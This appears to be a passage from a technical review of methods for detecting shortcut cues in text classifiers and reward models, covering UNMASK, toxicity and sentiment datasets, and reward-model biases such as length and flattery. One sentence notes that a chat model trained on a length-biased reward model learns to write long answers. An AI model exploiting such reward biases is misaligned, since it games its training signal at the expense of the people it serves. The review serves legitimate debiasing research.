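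In the same example, a single rewrite removes four patterns at once, as the program normally does when several patterns occur together, and each pattern is credited with the whole shift. Suppose that removing "no" from a hypothesis lowers the probability of contradiction by 8 points, removing "every" from the premise lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 9. Both patterns then get a score of 9. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are therefore upper bounds on each pattern's contribution. This holds as long as the patterns shift the probability in the same direction, which they usually should, since the program removes patterns associated with the same label.

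### Identity groups in toxic comments

The difference between joint and single effects was clear on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic and marked for eight identity groups. UNMASK again selected ten patterns, and joint rewrites suggested that BERT and RoBERTa used all ten. Removing one of these patterns, interjections, together with the others lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect.

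Six of the ten patterns contain words for identity groups, and together they cover six of the eight groups, missing only "male" and "female". The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the groups. Ebert and colleagues' top ten by average attribution, from a different set of comments, also consisted of insults and swear words. A short list of the strongest words will probably look like this for any toxicity classifier, since it should detect insults. Identity words might appear further down the list, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of reading only ten words than about PMI itself. GPT-4o also has an advantage because bias against identity terms is a well-known problem.

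Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form groups for retraining, to test whether they help to repair a model. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among toxic and non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities, was 59.0%.

UNMASK's patterns did best with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the final layer on data where each pattern is equally common with each label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8% with the nine patterns that also had an effect when removed individually, compared with 64.8% for the PMI words and 68.2% for PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical filter. With all ten patterns, it was 70.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points over three seeds, so the lead over filtered PMI words is uncertain.

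With another repair method, product of experts, UNMASK's patterns reached 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the PMI words. This method trains a weak model on the patterns alone and makes the main model concentrate on what the weak one cannot predict. Compared with the simpler lists, UNMASK made the classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic comments for all eight groups. Averaged over the 16 combinations of group and label, the lists differed by less than 0.6 points. The better list therefore depended on the repair method and on which group did worst.

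Results on natural language inference also show that a method can help fix a shortcut without finding it. A list of single words cannot express overlap between two sentences, but product of experts with PMI words still raised BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs that overlap but are not entailments from 9.5% to 40.1%. UNMASK's patterns raised it to an average of 54.3%, but results varied widely across the three seeds (37%, 51% and 75%), and the PMI result comes from only one seed.

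### The null result on sentiment

The sentiment words that failed UNMASK's editing test came from five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava present this null result as a sign that the test works.

The test did not examine the shortcut already known in IMDB, the numeric rating, because all ten patterns selected for that dataset are lists of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent". The statistical filter probably would not have rejected a pattern that matched only low ratings. If a rating from 1 to 4 appeared in 10% of negative reviews and 0.5% of positive ones, the pattern's odds ratio would be about 22, while the highest among the ten selected patterns was 6.67. More likely, GPT-4o either missed the ratings or proposed something like "contains a score out of 10", which covers both good and bad scores and so could have an odds ratio close to 1. GPT-4o saw no labels,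 so it had little reason to separate low scores from high ones.

An edit that has to preserve sentiment could have revealed reliance on ratings, because deleting "3/10" from a negative review leaves it negative and requires no replacement. The same rule nearly guarantees a null result for opinion words, since the rewrite has to express the same judgment in other words. An average IMDB review also has 231 tokens, and its other complaints remain after the edit. The average shift was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

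The results for toxic comments also count against Ravuru and Srivastava's argument that sentiment words are simply what the task measures. Insults are as relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to a bad review, yet removing the pattern with "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect. Perhaps the toxicity classifier depends on a few words, while the sentiment classifier can detect complaints phrased in many ways. Or the rewrites may have made the comments milder but left them just toxic enough to keep their label.

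The opposite kind of edit avoids the problem by keeping the cue and changing the correct answer. Román Jaimes, whose adjusted LMI ranked word pairs in SNLI, did this for the top-ranked pairs. He had a language model rewrite each premise to change the label and left the hypothesis, which contains the cue, unchanged. In one example, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside" and the rewritten premise puts the boys' trampoline inside. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis cannot get both versions right. ELECTRA-Small, a small classifier, got both the original and rewritten versions right in 63.5% of cases, although its ordinary accuracy was 89.4%. Training on both versions raised the 63.5% to 81.0%. The same approach would suit film reviews, where an editor could keep "terrible" and rewrite the rest as praise.

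### Models that score answers

A reward model scores answers, and developers use these scores to train chat models. If it gives long answers higher scores, the chat model will learn to write them. The reward model has a single output, like a classifier, so averaging its attributions over a corpus would be feasible. But many of the suspected shortcuts, such as length or a confident tone, don't belong to any particular token, so researchers have mostly tested them in other ways.

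A bias that is known in advance is fairly easy to measure. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) chose five features of style in advance, including length and exclamation marks, and split a benchmark by whether the better answer had more or less of each. FsfairX, a widely used reward model, picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was the longer one and 78% when it was the shorter one. A difference in difficulty between the two groups is unlikely to be the main reason, because a reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 97% and 96%. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five strong reward models and found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persist. They also found new biases, including a preference for the style of particular language models.

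Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery half of UNMASK to the benchmark from *RewardBench 2* (2025), which contains preferred and rejected answers in six categories. They write that the program recovers known biases of reward models, but they did not test any reward model. Their findings are about the benchmark's answers, and several have benign explanations.

In the Safety category, answers that refuse a request for personal information are far more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. The category tests whether reward models score refusals higher when refusing is appropriate, so refusing will often be correct. In the Ties category, where questions have many equally good answers, the names of Harry Potter's school houses are associated with preferred answers, probably because a question asks for one. In the Focus category, answers of more than 300 words are usually rejected,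 with an odds ratio of 6.39. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, so this pattern would lower a biased model's score. The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step", which is associated with preferred answers in mathematics, is a better candidate for an artefact. In the category for precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test the reward model and use its scores to guide the search. They give a language model two answers to the same prompt and ask for one-sentence descriptions of behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. A second model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description counts as successful if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other's falls. They train the first model to prefer successful descriptions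 to failed ones, so that it makes better guesses about answers it has not seen.

On 300 new pairs for FsfairX, the best version succeeded in both directions for 48% of its descriptions, up from 32% before this training. The rate was 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Searching without a fixed list helps, but more than half of the descriptions still failed after training. He and colleagues don't report how often adding and removing an irrelevant behaviour would succeed, which matters because a rewrite by a strong language model may raise the score just by improving the prose.

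They identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. These include padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and adding precise statements of uncertainty. Such statements sometimes improve an answer, so a person has to judge the list, as with a list of words.

They then inserted these behaviours into rejected answers and trained three reward models to keep rejecting those answers. On a benchmark of attempts to exploit reward models, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8% and RM-Mistral-7B from 70.2% to 78.7%. The third model, which started higher, gained one point. An equal amount of ordinary preference data produced 60% to 71% of each gain. On a second benchmark, which tests for biases in judging, ordinary data produced only a third of FsfairX's gain and a fifth of RM-Mistral-7B's, so the discovered biases contributed more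 there.

### Where the two approaches agree and disagree

The table compares what a cue's counts and attributions over a corpus suggest with what happens when researchers write or edit inputs to test the cue.

| Cue | Statistics over a corpus | Designed or edited inputs | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in inference hypotheses | Strongly linked to contradiction | BERT and RoBERTa both react to its removal | They agree because the cue is a common word |
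| Word overlap in inference | Invisible in rankings of single words | HANS and UNMASK both find it | No single word carries the cue |
| "Always" or "every" with "never" or "no" | Odds ratio of 10.01 with contradiction | No significant effect | 27 pairs were too few to decide |
| Ratings in IMDB | Clusters of gradient scores find them | Changing a rating can flip a prediction, but UNMASK never tested them | GPT-4o probably proposed no pattern for low ratings |
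| Opinion words in film reviews | High in most rankings | No effect in UNMASK | The edits had to keep the opinion |
| Insults in comments | Highest average attributions and PMI | Very large effects | They agree, but insults are relevant to the task |
| Identity terms in comments | Absent from the top ten words | Small average effect when inserted, large when removed jointly | Insults fill the top of the list, and joint edits can remove them along with the identity terms |
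| Length of answers | Long answers usually rejected in one part of RewardBench 2 | FsfairX does better when the preferred answer is longer | One result describes a benchmark and the other a model |
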